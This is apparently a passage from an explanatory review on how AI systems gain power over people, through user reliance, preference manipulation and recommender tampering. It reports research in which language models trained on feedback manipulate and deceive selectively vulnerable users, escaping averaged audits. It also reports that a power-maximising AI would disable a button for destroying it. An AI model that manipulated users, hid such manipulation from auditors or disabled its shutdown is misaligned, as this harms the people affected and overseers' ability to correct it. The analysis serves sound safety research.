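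In the plan-approval example, what the person can secure does fall as reliance grows. Suppose the person follows the AI on a share e of occasions and decides for themselves on the rest, taking its message into account. If the AI called bad plans good and good plans bad, the person could accept the plans it called bad whenever they decided for themselves. When e is at most one half, the AI can do the most harm by calling every plan good, because its message then carries no information about which plans are good.

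The person protects themselves best by counteracting their habit. When acting for themselves, they reject every plan the AI calls good and accept a plan it calls bad with probability e / (1 − e). Overall, they accept a share e of plans after either message, so the AI's choice of message makes no difference and they lose 0.4e. When e is above one half, they can't offset the habit completely, and their guaranteed value is 0.3 − e.

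| Share of occasions on which they follow the AI | Guaranteed value if the fallback ignores messages | Guaranteed value if they can use messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.175 | −0.10 |
| 50% | −0.35 | −0.20 |
| 75% | −0.525 | −0.45 |
| 100% | −0.70 | −0.70 |

This defence requires people to know how reliant they are, and the driver who gradually stops checking the route probably doesn't.

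Oberman's person is therefore only partly a decision-maker. When they act for themselves, they pass the tests in *Discovering Agents*, because they would choose a different fallback if their payoffs changed. Otherwise, they behave like Ben, and nothing they know or want affects what they do. As e rises from 0 to 1, the person's node changes from a decision node to a chance node.

The person also has no control over e. In the earlier example, a person with slight doubts about an AI that called every plan good stopped listening at the fourth plan. In Oberman's model, that person would grow more reliant for as long as the AI kept flattering them, however many bad plans they accepted. Oberman presents this as a deliberate worst-case assumption, which makes the guarantee hold regardless of the advice's quality. This supports using the model to calculate what someone can secure at a given level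 of reliance. It gives less support to the model's predictions of how reliance will grow, because an AI that had to stay useful to keep its users might behave quite differently.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

Guaranteed value is about one set of payoffs at a time. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, instead measure a person's power by how many different goals they could reach, and propose that AI systems should try to increase it. For each goal a person might have, the modeller calculates the probability that they would achieve it if they tried. Their power, in bits, is

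log₂ (sum over possible goals of probability²).

Someone who can choose freely between two results has 1 bit, and someone who can choose between four has 2. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals that people can reach reliably.

In the plan-approval example, suppose the possible goals are to accept the plan, to reject it, to make the right choice and to make the wrong one. A person without an adviser can be sure of achieving either of the first two, and can achieve each of the others with probability 0.7. They have log₂(1 + 1 + 0.49 + 0.49) = 1.58 bits. If a truthful AI advises them and they can use its advice as they like, they can achieve any of the four and have 2 bits. If they always follow the AI, their probabilities of achieving the four goals are 0.3, 0.7, 1 and 0, in that order, which gives 0.66 bits. The last two people would get the same average payoff in practice,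 but the one who always follows the AI scores lower on this metric.

Whether following a truthful AI leaves someone with more power than having no AI depends on which goals the modeller includes. If the only goals are making the right choice and making the wrong choice, the person who always follows the AI has 0 bits of power and the person with no adviser has −0.03.

Heitzig and Potham calculate these probabilities for what the AI will actually do. They use the worst case only in their model of how people choose, where people assume the worst about anything the AI hasn't committed to. This assumption gives the AI a reason to make commitments. It also avoids multiple equilibria, because the modeller can work out people's behaviour before choosing the AI's policy. Their successor paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives a similar formula from axioms. People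 in that model adapt to what they have seen the AI do, but they don't choose a best response to its policy because they can't observe it.

Because the metric assumes the AI will keep to its policy, it can miss a person's dependence on the AI's goodwill. Suppose someone could once tell good plans from bad ones but has lost the skill. While a truthful AI advises them, they can still reach all four goals and score 2 bits. Their score falls to 1.58 bits only if the AI stops being truthful. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will start to act at random or try to minimise people's power. The AI would then have a reason to help people keep their skills.

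Oberman suggests that these metrics could replace guaranteed value in the analysis of reliance. But the proof that more reliance never helps applies only to what people can secure even if the AI sends the worst messages. A measure based on the AI's actual policy can rise with reliance, as the average payoff with a truthful AI (0.3e) does.

### Domination

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone else has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that power is never used. He calls this *domination*. On this view, a servant with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Oberman presents guaranteed value as a way to quantify this idea. An AI that only recommends what the person would have done anyway leaves them no worse off, but their guaranteed value still falls as they come to rely on it.

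The two approaches can lead to opposite recommendations. Heitzig and Potham expect that an AI maximising their metric would usually disable a button that let people destroy it, since pressing it would permanently end the AI's help. Disabling the button may preserve people's ability to reach their goals if the AI really is helpful. By Pettit's standard, it makes their position worse, because it removes their protection in case the AI changes.

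Domination concerns interference that nobody can hold in check, so calculating the worst case over every possible message can overstate domination. If an auditor can enforce honest advice, the relevant worst case is the worst the auditor would allow. Guaranteed value also ignores how likely the worst case is, so by that measure a patient who always follows an excellent doctor's advice is as exposed as one who always follows a swindler's. This supports keeping second opinions available, but it doesn't help the patient choose between the doctor and the swindler.

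### Evidence on reliance

Oberman doesn't use data to estimate how fast reliance grows and fades. The paper cites *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of real conversations with language models, as evidence that people defer to AI systems. Deference alone doesn't show that the AI's messages caused it, or that people would keep deferring if the advice got worse. Someone who defers to a reliable adviser may be responding well to good advice, as Anna does.

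A stronger test would follow the same people over several months. Researchers could randomly assign them to a plain or a flattering version of an AI, keep the advice equally accurate in both, and occasionally include a wrong recommendation that participants could catch by checking. If the flattering version made people increasingly likely to follow the wrong recommendations, that would support Oberman's equation. If people instead became more cautious each time they discovered a mistake, the model would need an arrow from the quality of the advice to e.

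## When the AI changes what the person wants

An AI can also influence people by changing what they want, whereas a driver who comes to rely on an assistant for directions still wants to reach the same place. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it ends up supporting her unhealthy eating. Alice is sincerely happy with this, although it might have horrified her at the start.

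### A different choice without a false message

Suppose an AI soothes the person in the plan-approval example by reminding them, truthfully, that everyone approves a bad plan now and then. The plans are no better than before, but accepting a bad one now feels like a loss of 0.2 instead of 1. Accepting a plan without knowing anything about it is then worth

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = +0.16,

so the person accepts every plan. By their first preferences, the same choice is worth −0.4. The AI has not told them anything false, and they still know that 70% of plans are bad.

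Acceptance rises from 0% to 100%, so the policy effect is 1. This exceeds 0.6, the most that any form of communication could achieve with a person who reasons correctly, because that limit assumed fixed payoffs. The person accepts every plan once the felt cost falls below 3/7, or about 0.43, so the AI doesn't need to lower it as far as 0.2.

A smaller change also helps an AI that can commit to a rule for its messages. If a bad plan feels like a loss of 0.5, the person needs only one-third confidence in a plan to accept it, so the AI can get them to accept 0.3 / (1/3) = 90% of plans.

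Dahl's measure is the same whether we judge the result by the person's old preferences or their new ones. But the person loses 0.4 per plan by the old preferences and gains 0.16 by the new ones, so whether the AI has harmed them depends on which preferences we use.

### Three ways to model changing preferences

In a multi-agent influence diagram, each utility variable is a fixed function of its parents. The person's payoff depends only on the plan and their choice, so accepting a bad plan gives them −1 whatever the AI does. Only a modeller can change this number, by intervening on the payoff's mechanism variable from outside the model.

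One fix is to make the person's preferences a state variable. The modeller adds a chance node for the felt cost, with an arrow from the AI's action and arrows to the person's choice and payoff. The person's payoff is again a fixed function, now with the felt cost as an input. A path runs from the AI's action through the felt cost and the person's choice to the AI's payoff, so the diagram shows how an approval-seeking AI could benefit from soothing the person.

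The drawback is that this payoff uses the felt cost at the time of the choice, so the person's expected utility is 0.16 and the AI seems to have helped them. Carroll and colleagues argue that putting preferences into the state doesn't settle which preferences should count. The modeller has either chosen the current ones without defending that choice or left the question open.

A modeller can instead let the parameters of the person's utility function depend on the AI's action. The model then contains a separate payoff function for each setting of those parameters, and the AI's action determines which one the person acts on. The modeller can score any outcome with any of these functions, including ones the person no longer has. In a mechanised graph, this dependence adds an arrow into the mechanism variable of the person's payoff. *Discovering Agents* warns against relying on the path criterion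 for incentives when such arrows exist, so the modeller has to calculate the AI's incentives directly.

A model can also treat the person at different times as different agents. Economists have long used this approach for people whose priorities change. As *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* recounts, Strotz showed that if people's discount rates vary over time, the plan that looks best today may not look best tomorrow, even if they learn nothing new. Laibson later studied people who put extra weight on the present and found that they save too little even if they foresee their own impatience.

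In the plan-approval example, the earlier person, who would lose 1 from a bad plan, decides whether to use the AI, and the later person, who would lose only 0.2, decides whether to accept plans. If the earlier person foresees the soothing, they expect −0.4 per plan from using the AI and 0 from doing without it, so they decline to use it. This version shows how someone might protect their present preferences. But a game between a person's earlier and later selves can have many equilibria. Krusell and Smith found a continuum of them in a model of saving.

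### Dynamic-reward decision processes

A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of an AI that acts repeatedly. At each step, the world is in some state s and the AI takes an action a. The next state s′ depends on both, and the AI receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The AI's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

Carroll and colleagues define a *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process, which adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state. This covers their preferences, but also beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they judge events. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), and the AI's actions can change θ as well as s:

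T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ. If no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the process *normatively ambiguous*.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a believer by the next step, and leaving him alone turns him back. The two versions of Bob disagree about what the AI should do:

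| | AI leaves Bob alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Reward according to Bob as he naturally is | 10 | −100 |
| Reward according to Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of the rewards Bob would give at each step. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories gets −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone gets 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the AI turns him into a believer.

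The plan-approval example is ambiguous only if the AI can't tell the person which plans are good. Truthful advice is worth 0.3 per plan whether a bad plan feels like a loss of 1 or 0.2, because either way the person rejects plans they know to be bad. No other policy does better under either set of preferences, so an AI that served either set would tell the truth. The approval-seeking AI soothes the person because its goal is to get plans accepted.

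### Which preferences judge the outcome

To see where the choice of preferences matters, suppose the AI can't see the plans and can only soothe the person or leave them alone. It wants to serve the person, who would keep their first preferences without it. If it soothes them as they consider the first plan, they accept that plan and all the later ones. The table applies the eight notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare:

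| Notion of alignment | Which preferences judge each plan | Does the AI soothe the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has when the plan arrives | Yes, if there are at least four plans |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Yes |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | No |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | No |
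| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the AI may not alter how they develop | No |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, and the AI considers only the present plan | No |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could reach, and none may do worse than without the AI | No |

With real-time reward, the first plan counts as −0.4 and each later one as 0.16, so the total becomes positive at the fourth plan. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and cannot return from the second to the first. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without the change, an AI that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will cause the change.

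The final reward objective is even more permissive, because it gives no weight to the person's earlier objections. An AI with this objective would turn Bob into a believer even if it had only one step.

Five of the notions protect the person's first preferences here, but each has problems in other cases. For example, if Bob is already a believer when the AI first learns his preferences, initial reward requires the AI to keep him a believer. If he later changed his mind, the AI would change it back.

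Initial reward can also lead an AI to make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves his original ambition encourages him to write poetry and keeps encouraging him after he comes to hate it. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI.

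A myopic AI has no incentive to change someone's future preferences, but it also ignores the later harm its actions cause. A myopic recommender would show clickbait, which gets a good response immediately but leaves users disillusioned.

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are safer but can rule out almost every policy. ParetoUD requires a policy to be *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that it scores at least as high as inaction under every θ the person could reach. Among these policies, the AI chooses one for which no alternative scores higher under one θ without scoring lower under another. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction is also the only optimal policy under constrained real-time reward.

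Carroll and colleagues think developers already make these choices implicitly through existing training methods. Training a recommender to maximise clicks over time resembles optimising real-time reward. Training a language model on people's comparisons of finished answers is closer to optimising final reward, because an answer can influence the rater before the rater judges it. These correspondences are loose and depend on simplifying assumptions.

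The paper's strongest argument that no formula can settle the matter is a second story with the same rewards and probabilities as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy, she is glad of them and wants the AI to keep nudging her even when she is tired. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob. A rule that depends only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so whoever chooses the rule needs to know what the numbers represent.

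One reply is that the numbers are incomplete and a better model would include whatever makes Bob's case worse. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that designers could collect all the relevant information for a system that deals with every area of life.

### Simulated recommender systems

Earlier researchers studied preference change mainly in recommender systems, using simulated users. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) gave a learning algorithm 30 chances to recommend a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article to a user. There were five kinds of user, and a strongly left-wing one, for instance, at first clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

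With left-wing users, the algorithm spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on but which polarised them. After that, it could show them left-wing articles and get more clicks than before. It exploited polarisation with every kind of user except centrists.

Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting *user tampering* if its policy differs from the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had not affected users' later preferences. Without polarisation, the algorithm in their simulation would not have learned to recommend articles that users dislike, because doing so would have been pointless. They wrote polarisation into the simulation, with some support from studies of social media. Their result is therefore good evidence that a standard algorithm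 will exploit such an effect where it exists, but little evidence of how strong the effect is in real people.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict and prevent the changes that recommender systems cause in users' preferences. Their simulated users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the available content to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people towards those tastes.

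The researchers scored each recommender's choices by the user's current preferences, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. They called this last set "natural". They then trained some recommenders to maximise engagement alone and others to maximise the sum of the three scores. Each kind came in a short-sighted version and a long-term version:

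| Score | Engagement only, short-sighted | Engagement only, long-term | All three scores, short-sighted | All three scores, long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender that maximised engagement alone scored highest by its users' final preferences and lowest by their initial preferences. Training on all three scores raised the score by initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company that depends on engagement might not accept.

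Recommenders predictably do better on scores they trained on, so a more useful finding is that the method still worked when the researchers replaced the simulation's true rules with a model of users learned from 7,500 short records of their choices. Judged by the true rules, the long-term recommender trained this way had a total score of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for one trained on engagement alone. But the researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they had to assume they knew how users' choices reflect their preferences.

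### Removing the incentive

Penalising preference change requires a judgement about which changes are bad. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid that judgement. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. People's political beliefs might be an example. They propose training an AI to ignore any benefit it gets through its effect on the delicate part.

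Let Z be the delicate variable, a an action the AI is considering, and ā a default action. Instead of its ordinary expected payoff, the AI maximises

E[U(a, Z_ā)],

which is the payoff it would get from a if Z took the value it would have had after ā. The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses a similar comparison to detect incentives, and here it becomes the AI's objective.

In the plan-approval example, let Z be how large a loss a bad plan feels like to the person, and let the default be leaving the person alone. When the approval-seeking AI considers soothing the person, it calculates how many plans they would accept if a bad plan still felt like a loss of 1. They would accept none, so the AI gains nothing by soothing them.

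Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an AI trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but someone is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary AI pushes the person in and takes the short way. With a path-specific objective that treats the person's position as delicate, the AI calculates its reward as if they were still on the path, so it goes the long way. If they fall in for some other reason, it takes the short way. The AI can therefore respond to changes in the delicate variable, but has no reason to cause them.

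Rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model predicts from users' original preferences is a special case in which Z stays fixed at its initial value, provided the predictor excludes the effects of earlier posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people's interests also develop without the recommender. If a user becomes interested in politics on their own, a system that relies on an old model of their preferences will keep showing them too little political content. Farquhar and colleagues' more general method allows for this by predicting how preferences would have developed under a default policy, but this requires working out which changes would have happened anyway.

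The method removes the AI's incentive to change people's preferences, but the AI may still change them. Suppose people like an AI's reassuring tone and approve slightly more of its answers because of it, even when their felt cost stays at 1. That extra approval is enough for the AI to adopt the tone, and if the tone also lowers their felt cost, they will end up accepting every plan. By Dahl's measure, the AI has as much power over them as if it had intended this result.

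Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be *stable*, so that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Their own recommender simulation does not meet this requirement, because users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations caused some change. Three versions of the path-specific method slowed the change compared with ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it.

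The required quantity is also hard to estimate. Beyond a single step, no experiment can identify it without further assumptions, because nobody can observe a person who has received the AI's messages but has the preferences of someone who hasn't. Simulations avoid this difficulty only if they represent people accurately. Designers must also decide what counts as delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this is an ethical choice.

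### Language models trained on user feedback

Companies can train language models directly on users' reactions, such as thumbs-up clicks. To test the risks, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users in realistic settings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The models reliably learned extreme ways of getting good feedback, including manipulation and deception.

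In some runs, only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, and the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Averaging over people can hide this kind of manipulation. If an AI could soothe only 2% of people in the plan-approval example, it would raise average acceptance by just 2 percentage points, although its power over those people would be 1. An auditor who tested the AI on 50 randomly chosen users would have about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of missing all the vulnerable ones. When an AI can single out vulnerable users, they also lose the protection of sharing it with careful ones.

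The experiment is about gaming feedback, which overlaps with changing preferences but isn't the same thing. A model can win approval by lying about what it has done, without changing the user's preferences. The users were also simulated, so the experiment can't establish how many real people are vulnerable. Its main contribution is to show that an incentive to please users is enough for language models to learn selective manipulation.

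### When learning changes preferences

One objection to all these safeguards is that people's preferences also change when they learn. Teachers and therapists are supposed to influence what people want, and an AI that never did so would be useless as either. Preserving existing preferences isn't neutral either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that systems which hold people to their past preferences will become more misaligned as the world changes.

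Some of these cases involve beliefs more than preferences. Suppose the person overestimates the harm that bad plans do, and an AI shows them evidence that the true loss is only 0.2. They start to accept every plan, as they would if the AI had soothed them. But their preferences haven't changed, and they are better off by their original standards. A modeller can represent this with a chance node for the true loss and a fixed utility function.

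A tester can help distinguish the two cases by intervening to change the facts and checking whether the AI's effect on the person changes too. If bad plans really did cost 1, honest evidence would leave the person's estimate at 1, while a soothing AI would still lower the felt cost.

This test is less useful when no fact is in dispute. Diana knows what exercise is like, and Derek may not be able to decide from evidence alone whether to value poetry above happiness. Carroll and colleagues also point out that current methods for learning what people want do not separate preferences from beliefs, moods and biases, and that deciding how to separate them is itself a value judgement.

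*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much and how fast an AI changes people's preferences. It treats preference change as natural, and identifies the main problem as large or rapid shifts that an AI causes, especially if they leave people worse off. To measure an AI's influence, it compares how someone's preferences develop under the AI's policy with how they would develop under a baseline policy. The right baseline depends on the context, and might sometimes be minimal intervention.

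A limit of this kind would prevent sudden, large shifts in preferences, but a small shift can change a person's decisions more than a large one. If the disutility of a bad plan falls from 1 to 0.5, a person with no information about the plans still rejects them all. If it falls from 0.45 to 0.42, they start accepting every plan. The limit would also apply to good influences, such as a conversation that persuades someone to stop smoking.

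Another approach is to ask people in advance how they want to change. Diana could hire the trainer when she is full of energy, knowing that she will resent the nudges later. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people can express preferences about such changes directly, which it currently allows only indirectly. Diana's consent distinguishes her case from that of Bob, who never asked to become a conspiracy theorist. But relying on advance consent gives priority to a person's earlier preferences, so Alice could forbid herself junk food for life. Letting people withdraw their consent would solve that problem, but an AI that can change what they want might also change whether they want to withdraw it.
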